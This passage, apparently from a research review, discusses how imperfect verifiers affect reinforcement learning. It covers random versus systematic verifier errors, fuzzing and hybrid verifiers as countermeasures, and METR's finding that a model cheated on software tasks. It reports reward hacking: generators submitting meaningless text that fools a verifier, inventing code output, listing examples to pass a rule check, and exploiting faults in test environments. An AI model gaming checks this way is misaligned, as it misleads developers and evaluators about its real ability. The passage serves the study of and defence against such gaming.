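| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% (57%) | 42.1% (91%), 45.9% (106%) |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% (14%) | no test result |
| Format only | 21.3% (1%) | 26.0% (30%), 22.5% (16%) |

A hardware or software failure prevented testing of the models trained with 30% of verdicts reversed. On separate validation questions, two such runs had kept 61% and 83% of the gain after 60 steps.

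Selection loses accuracy because it relies on a single noisy verdict on each answer. If 5% of the answers to a question are right, a sample of 32 contains 1.6 right answers on average. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the verifier accepts about 1.4 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right about a third of the time. A majority vote scored 45.5%, well above selection with 30% of verdicts reversed.

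Training combines thousands of verdicts instead. If 10% of them are reversed, right answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so the reward still favours right answers. The reversals depend on the exact text of each answer, so the model has no general pattern to learn.

Hou also argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation exactly cancels the reduced difference in average reward. That claim is too strong, because reversed verdicts also change each group's standard deviation. The result for 10% errors doesn't depend on this argument, but it comes from only two noisy runs and one run with the correct grader.

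The percentages in brackets don't mean that training produced better answers. The maximum gain is 56 points for selection and 26 for training, so selection can lose a larger share and still gain more. With 10% of verdicts reversed, selection gained 32 points and training gained 24 and 28, on different sets of questions. However, selection had to generate 32 answers each time.

Some of the training gain may also have come from making the model's output less random. On validation questions, the original model scored about 21% when it sampled answers but 42% when it always chose the most likely token. Training could therefore improve sampled answers without teaching much arithmetic. This might explain why even the format check helped a little in training, although it was useless for selection because 94% of the original model's answers already had the right format.

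### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors also did limited damage in other experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the score from training with correct results. The true effect could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

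Another experiment replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best validation score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each verifier had only one training run, and the two differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made, so the comparison can't separate the effect of error rate from that of error type.

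Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems to test how the pattern of errors affects training. Random errors and consistent rejection of some right answers mostly slowed training, but consistent acceptance of certain wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off.

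In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With one such word, the model added a harmless phrase to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy again levelled off. With another, the model wrote code and made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. This collapse could happen even when the false positive rate was very low at the start. A verifier that made more errors could also do less harm. Accuracy levelled off when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, but could collapse when it accepted them on only one side.

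Verifiers used in practice have similar weaknesses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared programs that match mathematical answers by fixed rules with language models that judge whether two answers are equivalent. More than 99% of the answers the rule-based programs accepted were right, but the programs also rejected an average of 14% of right answers because they were written differently, and this share was higher for stronger generators.

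Training improved with a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected. The best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. After further training to recognise right answers, the small model accepted 62% of the right answers in a fixed set of difficult cases, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right.

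This apparently better verifier failed during reinforcement learning. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards it gave rose sharply while grades from GPT-4o, which served as the reference, fell. The generator had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The best score before the collapse was 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone. As in the gold-model experiment, the scorer's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict how it would behave once the generator had shifted towards answers it misjudged.

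The original small model didn't fail in the same way, but meaningless symbols fooled it 24% of the time in a separate test. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to discover this flaw, so a stronger generator might exploit a verifier that had seemed reliable.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Programming experiments can distinguish errors that the original model already made from errors that it learned in training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 MBPP tasks in two groups of runs that differed only in their tests. One group used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used MBPP+'s extra tests, about a hundred per task. Before running the main comparison, Zhang specified it and set the largest difference that would count as harmless.

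With the original tests, the main model's training reward was 8.4 points higher because it got credit for programs that failed the extra tests. But on new tasks, the two groups differed by only 0.2 points, and the statistical upper limit on the harm was 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

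The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, so training appears to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to exploit the tests. About 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were confirmed wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or time limits. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so training stronger models for longer could give different results.

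The multiplication experiment suggests one reason the effect is small. Zhang's weak tests accept different wrong programs on different tasks, whereas tampering with a test file could work on every task. Li and colleagues propose that this difference explains why some studies find that training amplifies exploits and others don't, but they haven't tested this explanation on large models.

Training can apparently also teach models to pass a check without doing the intended task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a general rule behind labelled examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the individual examples and their labels, which passed the check without stating a rule. Models without that training, such as GPT-4o, didn't do this. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't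 prove that the training caused the behaviour.

Weak tests are common in software engineering too. Zhang cites an audit of two collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These percentages don't show how often an agent would find or use such a gap.

### Countermeasures in training

Developers can look for a verifier's errors before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this by fuzzing, which feeds the verifier many generated inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Zhang instead ran 16 programs per task from the untrained model through both sets of tests. The results predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. An audit like this takes little compute, but it can't find exploits that the model discovers only during training.

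Which errors the developers fix also matters. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many false positives. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed errors specific to individual problems. Accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward during training was at least 0.97 in every case, so the developers couldn't have noticed the difference from it.

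Another option is a verifier that is harder to manipulate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues recommend rules where they work well, and otherwise a hybrid of rules and a model. For the model, they found that verifiers giving a verdict directly were much more robust than those that write out their reasoning first. Meaningless symbols fooled the two direct verifiers they tested only 0.2% of the time. In a training run with one of them, rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference grades throughout. Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, but the tricks worked 12.0% of the time on a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, compared with 1.2% on a general model of the same size.

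A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevents drift but also blocks useful changes. When each multiplication problem had its own false positive, ordinary training suppressed those errors and reached about 98% accuracy. A penalty of 0.3 kept the errors at their original share and reduced accuracy to 82%.

Developers can also check some answers independently during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses correctness labels for a sample of answers to adjust the direction of training. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced exploitation of the verifier and increased correctness. The approach requires reliable labels, which are expensive for the tasks where verifiers are weak.

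Rao and colleagues reduce the number of accidental passes by sampling only two answers per problem. If both are wrong, the model sees the reference answer and writes a correction, which the system keeps only if the reasoning alone leads to that answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average score of 22.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 20.7% for training on the best of 16 answers. Training on the better of two answers, without corrections, reached 21.7%, so most of the improvement on this model came from sampling fewer answers.

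### When cheating changes the measurement

Gaming also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. The research group METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

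In June, METR (2026) reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

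| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and it could inflate the result if the model tends to cheat when it would otherwise fail. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

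Undetected cheating also inflates an oracle bound, as loose tests do, and the inflation grows as the list of sampled outputs gets longer. If a model withholds good answers it could have given, the oracle bound understates its ability.
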